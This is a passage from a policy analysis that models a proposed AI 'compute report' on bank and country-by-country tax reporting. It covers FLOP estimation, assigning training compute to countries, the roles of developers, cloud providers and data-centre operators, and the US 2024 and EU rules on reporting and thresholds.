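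Customers also reacted to the threat of being reported. After a government announced an exchange agreement, companies with owners in that country were around 10% more likely than others to close their accounts. People with accounts in their own names mostly waited until the last few months before reporting began. Bomare and Collin suggest that company owners may have had better professional advice.

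Even an independent bank has less reason to be careful with reports that go abroad. Denmark cannot fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore collects no extra tax if its banks report Danish customers accurately. To estimate how often banks failed to report, Boas and colleagues used the transfer records to identify 20,383 Danes who had transferred money to or from their own foreign account in both 2019 and 2020. The tax office could match only 48% of them to a report. Imperfect matching explains part of the shortfall, since the office could match only 68% of all the reports it received to a specific person. Allowing for this implies that banks sent no report for about 30% of the group, who held roughly 17% of its foreign wealth.

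Some of these failures were probably accidental, for example when a customer moved to Denmark and did not tell the bank. Banks performed much better in countries where the government also uses their reports to fill in residents' tax returns. These banks already had reporting systems and were used to reporting, and officials in their own country would have noticed errors.

Even when a foreign bank's report arrived, it was less effective than a domestic one. Danes evaded tax on at least 16% of the foreign interest and dividends that banks had reported to their tax office in 2019, compared with around 40% of self-employment income and under 1% of income reported by Danish third parties. Some people may not have realised that the tax office had the information. Others may have guessed, correctly, that it could not check every discrepancy, since so many turned out to be mistakes. Some people did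 respond when the tax office told them what it knew. In June 2018, 8% of those who had just received a letter about their foreign accounts corrected an earlier tax return, compared with less than 1% of those who had not. The tax office did not choose the recipients at random, so the letters may not explain the whole difference.

Parrinello, like Bomare and Collin, wants governments to make banks report every account they hold, whoever manages the money. Banks already collect most of the necessary information, and supervisors would have far fewer institutions to check. The change would not stop a bank from deliberately leaving a customer out, because its own government would still be the only one able to inspect its records.

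## What a compute report would count, and for which country

Bank reports and country-by-country tax reports list amounts of money, which every government already knows how to count. A compute report would need a unit for AI computing and a rule for deciding which country each piece of computing belongs to. There is published work on the unit, mainly because the European Union had to tell developers how to measure training compute. No one seems to have published a rule for assigning computing to countries, so anyone designing a compute report would have to extrapolate one from the tax form.

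### One training run in three countries

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for estimating training compute from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips run well below their peak performance because they spend much of their time moving data or waiting for earlier steps to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives a range of 20% to 60% of peak for language models.

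Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of it. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. After 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, they reach 10^26 FLOP, the amount above which President Biden's order required a report. The run has used about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour).

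The developer has put the chips in three foreign countries, called Fjord, Plain and Delta. The electricity figures are based on an assumed draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by servers and cooling.

| | Fjord | Plain | Delta | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the run | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Chips | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Chip-hours, million | 34.7 | 20.8 | 13.9 | 69.4 |
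| Electricity, gigawatt-hours | 49 | 29 | 19 | 97 |
| FLOP | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

Each host government could have perfect records of its own data centres and still find less than 10^26 FLOP. (Each would find more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 unless the developer divided the run equally among ten or more countries.) Adding up the three figures helps only if somebody knows that they belong to the same run, and the data centres' records may not show that. The developer knows because it planned the run, so if it had to report all its computing in one document, its home regulator could work out the total.

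Training across distant sites is inefficient because the chips constantly exchange results. Sastry and colleagues count chips in different places as one cluster if they work as a single system, but note that developers usually keep chips together for this reason. A developer can avoid the inefficiency by training in the three countries one after another, and the host governments' figures would be just as incomplete.

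### Chips, hours, electricity or operations

A count of installed chips shows how much computing a country could do, but a chip may be idle or in use by a customer in any country. Even this count is hard to obtain. The method in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* records which types of AI chip nine large cloud companies offer in each of their regions, but not how many, and it leaves out private clusters. A 2023 pilot covered six companies and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Only 13 OECD members had public cloud chips suited to training advanced systems as well as running them.

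Chip-hours measure use, and cloud customers usually pay by the hour, so both provider and customer have invoices. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably use billing and basic technical data to estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was training a model or running one. But an hour on an old chip provides much less computing than an hour on a new one. Even on identical chips, the 69 million chip-hours in the example could produce from 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% of peak speed to 1.5 × 10^26 at 60%. Developers can also train with less precise numbers, which typically doubles a chip's peak speed and would raise the upper figure to 3 × 10^26. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision.

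Utilities already meter electricity, but the meter covers the whole building, including other customers and the cooling, which needs more power in a hot country. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) also points out that different devices use different amounts of power for the same computation. A utility bill could help an official judge whether a reported figure is plausible, but could not replace that figure.

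FLOP is the unit that laws use and the one most closely related to what a model can do. No meter shows it, so the developer has to calculate it. Besides the hardware formula, there is one based on the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes. For each token, the computer performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to produce a prediction and about four to correct the model. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25. Across 23 models, they found that the results of the hardware and model formulas differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

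Erben and colleagues want developers to use both formulas and report an average. Having both would also be useful in a compute report. The model formula can give only the total for the run, because parameters and tokens have no location. The hardware formula can be applied to each site separately and the results added together. A developer could therefore use the hardware formula for each country's figure and the model formula to check the total. The two totals will never match exactly, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%, reported to two significant figures.

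### The lines of the form

The tax form covers a group's whole business, but a compute report limited to training would leave out a growing part of AI computing. Models also use chips to answer customers, and some recent ones improve their answers by computing for longer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all the compute used to develop and run a model, but concedes that this would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because a regulator would have to learn what the compute was for.

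The table sets out a possible compute report next to the tax form. The last column gives the nearest precedent for each line.

| Tax form | Compute report | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from unrelated and related parties | Chip-hours on rented chips and on the group's own chips | Cloud invoices |
| Profit before tax | FLOP used for training | European Commission, for the whole model only |
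| Accumulated earnings | FLOP from earlier years in models still in development | European Commission, for the whole model only |
| Tangible assets | Number and type of chips the group owns or rents | OECD, for types of public cloud chip only |
| Employees, stated capital, tax | None needed | None |
| No counterpart | FLOP used for everything else, such as answering customers | *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, without countries |
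| List of companies and their activities | List of large training runs, with dates and places | European Commission, without places |
| Space for explanations | Methods, estimates and exclusions | European Commission; Casper and colleagues |

There are precedents for what to count, but dividing the count by country is new. The EU already requires a notice about each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the amount of compute and how the developer estimated it, but does not mention where the chips are.

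Casper and colleagues ask for the most detailed explanations. They want an itemised report that an outsider could audit, with the purpose, calculation and final figure for each activity and a justification for anything left out. They compare this to the records companies send to financial regulators, and acknowledge that it would add to the regulatory burden and put sensitive information at risk.

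The lines of a compute report could also be checked against each other more strictly than those of the tax form. In the hearing-aid example, 12 employees and €180 million of profit could be legitimate. But 100 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second can perform at most about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, so a developer that reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP on them would have made a mistake or a false statement.

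### Where the computing took place

The tax form lists each company under the country where it is resident for tax. The obvious rule for a compute report is to count each operation in the country where the chip that performed it is located, regardless of who owns the chip or where the engineers work. This rule works well in simple cases but is harder to apply when chips are rented, models are moved between countries, or data is bought.

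The tax form has a line for a country only if the group has a company or taxable branch there. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that rented 2,300 chips in Indonesia, may have had neither, so its report under the tax rule could have left Indonesia out. The compute report would therefore have to cover chips that a group uses as well as those it owns. It should also list chip-hours used separately from chip-hours rented out, because the data centre's owner might report the same hours and officials could count them twice.

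A company that rents chips usually chooses the region, so it knows the country. A company that buys data generated by another company's model may not, because it receives the text through an online service without learning how much computing was used or where. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate the amount from the market price of compute. The location would remain unknown, so the form would need an entry for unknown locations, like the "stateless" line for companies with no tax residence.

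**A model begun in one country and finished in another.** A developer can copy a partly trained model to another country and continue training there. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model, so moving it abroad does not reset the compute count. A yearly report could reset it, however. If the 29-day run starts in Fjord on 15 December and moves to Plain at New Year, the first year's report has about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the second has 4 × 10^25. The table has a line for earlier years so that the second report includes the compute already used and gives the full 10^26.

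Sometimes one company finishes a model that another company started. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in Plain to modify it. The company stays below the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the total compute is more than 10^26 FLOP. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the threshold falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP if the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. The company would then be well above the threshold. A compute report could avoid this inconsistency by showing 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in Plain in either case, with a note that the work started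 from another company's model.

Casper and colleagues generally exclude the compute behind freely available models. They suggest an exception for models that the developer released within the previous six months or so. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it to continue training, and leave out the compute it had already used.

**Fine-tuning**, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks, counts towards the EU's total. The American order of 2023 did not settle whether it should count, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). In a compute report, fine-tuning would be a small number, though its effect on the model could be large. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI adapted from Llama. One stage of its fine-tuning took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth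 of what the original training used, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. If this stage had taken place in Delta, Delta's line in the report would have been almost zero.

The study would let developers leave out the details of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's compute. This is reasonable for techniques, but it would be a bad rule for countries, because a developer reporting a run of 10^26 FLOP could omit almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP done abroad, which is nearly twice the EU's threshold. The tax form's rule of including every country, however small the amount, would suit a compute report better.

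Producing **synthetic data**, which is one model's output used to train another, can take more computing than the training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. If the games had been run in Plain and the learning in Fjord, a report that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computing, including all of Plain's.

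Published rules differ on whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100. Erben and colleagues would count the computing for data that depend on the model being trained, as in AlphaGo Zero. They would leave out data that could equally train another model, partly because an auditor can rarely tell which model produced them, but they acknowledge that the text of the AI Act suggests otherwise.

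A similar disagreement concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Commission leaves out the computing used to train the larger model, but Casper and colleagues would include it, since otherwise a developer can make an expensive project look cheap. They say this happened with DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training another DeepSeek model that helped teach it.

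These disagreements matter a great deal for a law that regulates models one at a time, but they would matter less for a report on a company's computing in each country, because the report would list the larger model's training and the generation of the data in the country where each took place. A regulator could then count them toward a particular model's total if its own law required it.

### One large run or many small ones

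If Plain's line shows 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training in a year, that could be a single model near the frontier, 12 models at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or 1,200 models of 10^23 FLOP, the size at which the Commission begins to treat a language model as general-purpose. A safety regulator would care far more about the first case than the last, but the total is the same in all three.

The tax form has the same weakness, but tax auditors can ask for the local file. Officials reading a compute report would probably need more detail from the start, because a model's possible dangers depend on the size of each run. The simplest remedy is to list every run above 10^25 FLOP, with its dates and countries.

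The developer would have to apply that line to the whole run before dividing it. A run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, split in the same proportions as before, would put 1.25 × 10^25 in Fjord, 7.5 × 10^24 in Plain and 5 × 10^24 in Delta. If the line applied to each country separately, only Fjord's part would be listed, and it would look like a small run unrelated to the other two parts.

Companies would object that officials, and anyone who stole the list from them, could tell from it when a new model is coming. A less revealing version would give the size of the largest run in each country and the number of runs in each broad size class. Officials could use it to distinguish the three cases above, but not to link the parts of a divided run.

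### Thresholds for a run and for a company

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to a single model, while the €750 million threshold for tax reports applies to a whole corporate group. This difference affects how easily a company can stay below each threshold.

A group usually has to give up some sales to keep its revenue under €750 million, but a developer can keep a model under 10^25 FLOP just by planning a slightly smaller run. Even that may be unnecessary, because the Commission's 30% error margin lets a developer estimate 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that turns out to use almost 1.3 × 10^25.

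A developer may also be able to divide the work among several models and then combine them. If it combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, the total under the Commission's guidelines is 10^26. Erben and colleagues would usually count only the largest model's compute, here 10^25, when the developer uses the ten as a starting point for a new model. They concede that this could let developers hide compute, but say there is no evidence yet that anyone does.

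A threshold on the company's total compute over a year would be harder to avoid in these ways. About 7,900 chips like those in the example, running all year at 40% of peak, would reach 10^26 FLOP. But this threshold would include companies that only run finished models for customers, and it would miss a small developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on one ambitious model and little else.

The two thresholds could be combined, so that a company would have to file if its yearly total exceeded 10^26 FLOP or if any single run exceeded 10^25. Casper and colleagues recommend a similar pairing of compute and cost, either of which can trigger a duty. Data written by people cost a lot but use almost no compute, while machine-generated data are cheap but use a great deal, so a developer that lowers one figure may raise the other. Casper and colleagues also recommend counting legal entities in a formal partnership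 as one developer, which would stop companies from dividing a run among partners to stay under a threshold.

Any fixed FLOP threshold will also become outdated much faster than a revenue threshold. The €750 million threshold has stayed the same since 2015 with little harm, but the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing four- to five-fold a year, according to Erben and colleagues. They recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Bertuzzi's April 2026 article for the regulatory news service MLex, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

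A high threshold makes sense if each model above it requires a safety assessment, because regulators have few people to do them. A compute report takes much less work for both companies and regulators, so its threshold could stay lower for longer. Companies would also need to know the threshold before the year began, to keep the right records. This is an argument against an automatic threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known run, which would change whenever a rival announced a larger model. Erben and colleagues discuss this option but do not favour it.

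### When the report would arrive

The tax deadlines, 12 months for filing and 15 for exchange, are long compared with a training run. Erben and colleagues estimate that most large runs take two to four months, and the 29-day run is shorter. Suppose that run lasts from 1 to 30 March 2027 and the developer releases the model on 1 July. The table compares the tax deadlines with a hypothetical quarterly report due 30 days after the quarter ends, and with two forms of advance notice.

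| Rule | Governments learn of the run | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|
| Tax deadlines, home regulator | 31 December 2028 | 18 months after |
| Tax deadlines, other governments | 31 March 2029 | 21 months after |
| Quarterly report | 30 April 2027 | 2 months before |
| EU notice, if the developer finishes its estimate on 28 February | 14 March 2027 at the latest | 3½ months before |
| First notice proposed by Erben and colleagues | 1–8 February 2027 | About 5 months before |

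A tax authority can tolerate the long delay because it can usually still reopen the company's accounts and collect the money, but a safety regulator cannot undo two years of a model's use. If the largest runs kept growing at the same rate, they would be 16 to 25 times the size of this one by the time other governments read about it. The report would then be useful mainly as a historical record and for comparison with later ones.

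Quarterly reports would provide most of the information earlier, around the time of a model's release. For a four-month run starting on 1 January, the first report would arrive on 30 April, as training ended. Quarterly reports would also suit developers that keep updating a model and never have a clear final run. However, companies would have to file four times a year instead of once, using estimates they may later have to correct.

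A regulator would learn of a training run before it starts only if the developer gave advance notice. The Commission expects developers to estimate the compute before the main run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues would prefer a first notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. This timetable is a little optimistic by their own account, since they think developers can typically be sure of passing the threshold only one to three weeks beforehand.

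A notice given that early can only describe a plan. The developer can state how many chips it has booked and in which countries, but a cluster may come online late or the developer may move to another site halfway through. The regulator also could not test the model, because it would not exist yet. A later report would therefore have to confirm what happened, and the yearly report could do that after the company had reconciled its figures with its invoices.

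The EU notice would be the easiest starting point, since it would need only one more line, listing the countries where the chips are. But developers have to send it only for models they mean to offer on the EU market. A company could train a larger model in Fjord and keep it for its own researchers without sending a notice, and its home regulator might want to know about that model too.

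## Who would file a compute report

Action 13 requires a group's ultimate parent to report on the group, while the Common Reporting Standard requires banks to report on their customers. A compute report could likewise come from the developer's parent or from the compute provider that rents chips to the developer. The country where the chips are could also require a report from the data-centre operator, much as a tax office can require one from a local subsidiary when the parent's country sends nothing. Of these companies, only the parent could complete the whole form. The provider is the best source of a second record, unless it belongs to the developer.

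### The developer's parent

The parent company knows which chips were used for which model, for how long, and what its other chips were doing. It can therefore add up the computing used in a run spread over several countries, and the home regulator can always order it to answer.

Its knowledge is weaker where it buys a service from somebody else, such as generated training data or chips rented through a reseller.

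The parent company also has the most reason to hide its runs. A run above a legal threshold brings extra duties, and a list of runs would show competitors what the company is planning. A Chinese developer that rents restricted chips abroad may be willing to tell the Chinese government, but it would object if that government passed the report to the United States. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already depend largely on AI companies' own reports, and that the companies' incentives to obscure the results are growing.

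### The compute provider

To bill a customer, a provider records the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and these records would be hard for the customer to falsify. It also monitors power and the traffic between machines to keep them running. Heim and colleagues therefore describe providers as natural record keepers, which could store this information and give it to a regulator when the law required it. Providers cannot normally see the customer's code, data or model.

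From the billing records, a provider can calculate the most computing a customer could have done. In the earlier example, a provider that rented out all 69 million chip-hours would know they were enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP. The records would not show whether the customer had trained one model or ten, or had used the chips to answer questions from the public. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, estimate that developing a model can use two to four times as much compute as its final training run. A customer that spent all 10^26 FLOP on one model may therefore have used only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the final run.

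Traffic between machines can help identify training, which keeps thousands of chips busy in a steady pattern with little communication to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, and real customers' work would be more varied. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could disguise training by running the chips inefficiently, though this would be expensive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars.

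The provider is least certain of who the customer is. Banks have the same problem, and they deal with it through know-your-customer checks, in which they verify a client's identity before opening an account. Egan and Heim proposed that the United States require similar checks from compute providers. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP, initially at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. It revises the threshold regularly.
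2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP. It issues warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider checks its incorporation papers, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and asks what the computing is for. Where relevant, it also investigates anyone to whom the customer is subletting. If the checks are unfinished when the customer reaches the threshold, the provider cuts off access.
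4. The provider keeps the records and reports to the government only customers that fit a high-risk profile. Signs of risk could include close links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models have used.

An ordinary developer with clear funding would pass Egan and Heim's checks, and its home regulator would receive nothing. The Common Reporting Standard, by contrast, requires a bank to report every foreign resident's account that the rules cover. A compute report could use Egan and Heim's identity checks, but it would also need a duty to report all customers above the threshold.

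Heim and colleagues come closer to the bank model in a short passage about privacy disputes between allies. They suggest, without working out the details, that American providers could report on a foreign customer to the government of the allied country where that customer is based, in return for some exchange of information with the US government. Unlike a bank, which reports to its own government, the provider would report directly to the foreign one.

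Egan and Heim expect that if one country alone required providers to report their customers, customers who valued privacy would move to providers elsewhere. The American experience with banks suggests that a legal duty to report is not enough without enforcement. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the requirement to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

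Egan and Heim expect the reporting burden to be lighter than in banking, because few providers can supply this much computing and only a handful of customers need it. With so few customers, each one matters more to the provider. Heim and colleagues warn of unusually strong incentives for false reporting where provider and customer are closely tied, as Microsoft was with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. A provider that has invested in a developer gains directly when the developer's next model succeeds, whereas a bank has little to gain from a customer's tax evasion.

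A customer can also divide its work among providers, as people once split cash deposits to stay below the reporting limit. Heim and colleagues think this is impractical at the frontier. If the threshold is slightly above the compute used to train today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. But a run just above the threshold needs only two. If two providers each supplied half of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP training run, each would record 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Providers could compare records, although American competition law may restrict this. The parent's report avoids the problem because it adds up the compute the company uses across all its providers.

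### The data-centre operator in the host country

The comparison with local filing is weaker. A subsidiary belongs to the group, so it can ask its parent for the whole tax report, but a data-centre operator may be only a landlord. It knows who rents its halls and how much electricity they use, but it has no right to a tenant's records from other countries.

An operator can easily provide only limited information, as European rules show. Heim and colleagues describe an EU requirement for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance, including installed power, energy use and data traffic. These figures would help an official check whether a site could hold 20,000 chips, but not identify whose model was training on them.

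Operators want to keep their tenants. Any report would go to the host government first, so the home regulator would see it only if the host passed it on.

An operator's report could still be useful as an inventory. The number of sites is manageable. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and only a minority of these hold AI chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts would run about 7,000 chips, which could perform roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If a host government asked operators only to name each tenant using at least 10 megawatts, it would have a short list to compare with the developers' reports.

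### The American proposals of 2024

The United States came close to requiring reports from two of these groups. In January 2024 it proposed that cloud providers check customers' identities and report on AI training, and that September it proposed quarterly reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, however small, and their beneficial owners. Providers would have had to record names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses from which customers logged in, and keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used. They would also have had to record where a customer would use the service, whereas a compute report would need the location of the chips.

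Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, according to JD Supra's *Deadline to comment on proposed rules*. The deadline for reporting was 15 days, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). The duty would have applied only to training the provider knew about. The proposal took its definition of knowledge from the export regulations, where it includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by ignoring obvious signs.

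The January rule was designed to monitor foreign customers of American cloud providers. It exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all American, and Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI and US IaaS* notes that on its face the rule did not apply to foreign providers. The US government would have learned about an Indonesian developer training a model on Amazon's servers, but not about an American developer renting servers from a company in Abu Dhabi.

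The September proposal from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have filled some of that gap. It would have required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report every quarter on their activities and their plans for the following six months, and owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2024). BIS had already collected such information from developers once, through a compulsory survey in January 2024.

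This is probably the closest official precedent for a compute report filed by a developer, though it was not designed to find runs split between sites. The 2023 presidential order behind it covered clusters with a speed above 10^20 operations per second and a fast internal network. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example have a combined peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, so the clusters in Fjord, Plain and Delta would each have been well below the threshold.

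President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and with it the instruction behind both kinds of training report. Identity checks for cloud customers also rest on a 2021 order about cyberattacks. A notice from the White House (2025) that March extended the national emergency underlying the 2021 order, so the identity checks kept that legal basis. The Department of Commerce had not finalised the January 2024 rule by then, and it seems to have finalised neither proposal since.

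Later American rules have worked through chip exports. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, companies selling computing services to train certain advanced models were to treat it as a warning sign if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a foreign country not on a list of close American allies. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026, described earlier, requires the exporter to find out whom the data centre will serve. Neither rule requires developers to report their computing.

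### Duties that could feed a report

Several laws already require companies to measure computing or keep records related to it. The table shows what each could contribute.

| Rule | What it requires about compute | Computing abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers document training compute and notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP | Included, if the model is for the EU market; no location required |
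| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | No figure to report; safety duties begin above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Counts towards the threshold; no location required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Counts towards the threshold; no location required |
| US remote-access chip rule, since November 2026 | Exporters check whom a data centre will supply with computing | Yes, but only for chips supplied to certain companies, mainly Chinese |
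| EU data-centre energy reporting | Operators report power and energy use | No |

Of these rules, only the EU AI Act requires developers to report their training compute to officials, and none requires a breakdown by country. But a developer must add up its training compute worldwide to tell whether California's law applies. Large developers should therefore already have most of the figures that a parent company would need to report.

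### A developer's own data centre abroad

Suppose a developer based in Home has a subsidiary in Fjord that runs 40,000 chips only for the group. The chips perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed. The parent reports that 1.5 × 10^26 went into training and the rest into answering customers' requests.

A provider's report would add nothing, because the provider is the developer's own subsidiary. It would be like the Danish dentist having her own company report on her bank account. The January 2024 proposal would not have helped, because it covered only computing sold or offered to customers. Egan and Heim want their scheme to cover in-house computing eventually, but think this would probably require further legal authority. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections, but Home's inspectors have no right to enter a building in Fjord.

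Local filing works better here than in the other cases because the operator belongs to the group. Fjord could require the subsidiary to hand over the whole group's compute report. Fjord would also have its own evidence, such as chip import records and an electricity demand of about 56 megawatts. This evidence would support the total of 5 × 10^26, but it would fit just as well if the developer had used 4 × 10^26 for training. Only the developer's internal records would show how much went to training.

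### A rental through a reseller

Suppose the developer wants 10,000 chips for 90 days, enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It sets up a company in Hub, which rents the chips from a reseller in Delta. The reseller rents them from a cloud provider, whose servers are in a landlord's building in Plain. Each company has accurate records.

| Whose records | Customer named | Use recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord in Plain | Cloud provider | 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity |
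| Cloud provider | Reseller in Delta | 21.6 million chip-hours |
| Reseller in Delta | Company in Hub | 21.6 million chip-hours |
| Developer's parent in Home | None; it is the user | One training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |

If governments copied the bank reporting system without changes, the provider's report would go to Delta, where its customer is based, and Home would receive nothing. Banks look through a passive company to the people behind it, but the reseller is an active business, so the provider would not have to look through it.

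The January 2024 proposal dealt with this by requiring American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers ran the same identity checks. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, a law firm briefing, describes how the duties applied to both providers and resellers. The reseller in Delta would then have had to identify the company in Hub and its beneficial owners.

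Even a careful check might not have revealed the developer. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If the developer is a listed company whose largest shareholder has 6%, no individual owns 25% of the company in Hub. The reseller might correctly record the director who runs that company without naming the developer. This definition suits money-laundering investigators, who are looking for a person, but a home regulator needs to identify the parent company. A compute provider would therefore also need to ask for the customer's ultimate parent, as BIS's recent chip rules do.

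The developer's parent could report the run, since it owns the company in Hub. But it might not know that the chips were in Plain if the reseller advertised only "Asian capacity". The reseller would have to pass the chips' location down to the customer and the customer's identity up to the provider. A shared contract number would also help officials avoid counting the same run three times. The cloud provider, the reseller and the parent could each report the same 21.6 million chip-hours, which would add up to almost 65 million.

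### A joint venture with no controlling parent

Finally, suppose that three developers, based in Home, Works and Hub, each own a third of a new company, and none of them controls it. The company rents chips in Plain and trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Action 13 follows the consolidated accounts, where groups normally record a jointly controlled company as a single investment and don't add in its revenue and staff. The partners' country-by-country reports would usually leave out such a joint venture, and it would file its own report only if it had companies or branches in other countries and its revenue reached €750 million. If compute reports followed the same rule, a joint venture's run might not appear in any report, even if it was above every threshold in the table.

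Dividing the run equally would be little better, because each partner would report 4 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold. If each reported the whole run, an official adding up the reports would get 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the actual total.

The provider has the most complete information in this case, because it has one customer and a record of all the chip-hours. The January 2024 proposal listed joint ventures among the entities that could be customers, so a provider would have had to identify this one. But the provider's report would go to the country where the joint venture is based, which might be only one of the partners' countries, or none of them. Asking for the ultimate parent would not help, because the joint venture doesn't have one. Asking for every company that owns at least 25% would identify all three partners, but would miss every partner in a venture split equally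 among five.

The simplest solution would be to treat the joint venture as a parent and make it file whenever its computing passes the threshold, whatever its revenue. It would name every partner in its report, however small their share, and its government would send a copy to each partner's home regulator. The partners would mention the joint venture in their own reports without adding its FLOP to their totals. This fits Casper and colleagues' recommendation to count companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

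Partners may train a model together without creating a company, for example by training separate parts and then merging them. They could nominate one partner to file for all of them, as a multinational group can nominate a surrogate parent for its tax report. If they could not agree on one, each would have to report the whole run and name the others, so that officials could remove the duplicates.

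## How a false or missing report would come to light

Tax officials seldom check a country-by-country report line by line. They look for odd figures, compare them with records they already hold, and may open an audit if they find no good explanation. Officials could check a compute report in much the same way, but more of their evidence would be physical, because chips need buildings and electricity.

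### From an odd ratio to an audit

In September 2017, nine months before the first exchange, the OECD published a handbook for tax authorities with 19 warning signs to look for. Some concern the group's structure, such as patents held in a different country from the researchers, or a company with no tax residence. Others are ratios that software can calculate for every country on the form. For the hearing-aid group described earlier, four of them would be:

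| Ratio | Home | Works | Hub | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of revenue | 2.7% | 3.2% | 23.7% | 10.4% |
| Tax accrued as a share of profit | 25% | 20% | 5% | 8.2% |
| Profit per employee | €8,300 | €3,600 | €15 million | €27,500 |
| Profit as a share of capital and accumulated earnings | 6.7% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 16.4% |

Hub stands out on the first three ratios but barely on the last. Its company has kept €900 million of past profits, which increases the denominator, so this ratio looks more normal the longer the arrangement lasts. The OECD also has doubts about this ratio, partly because groups can inject capital into a company for tax reasons.

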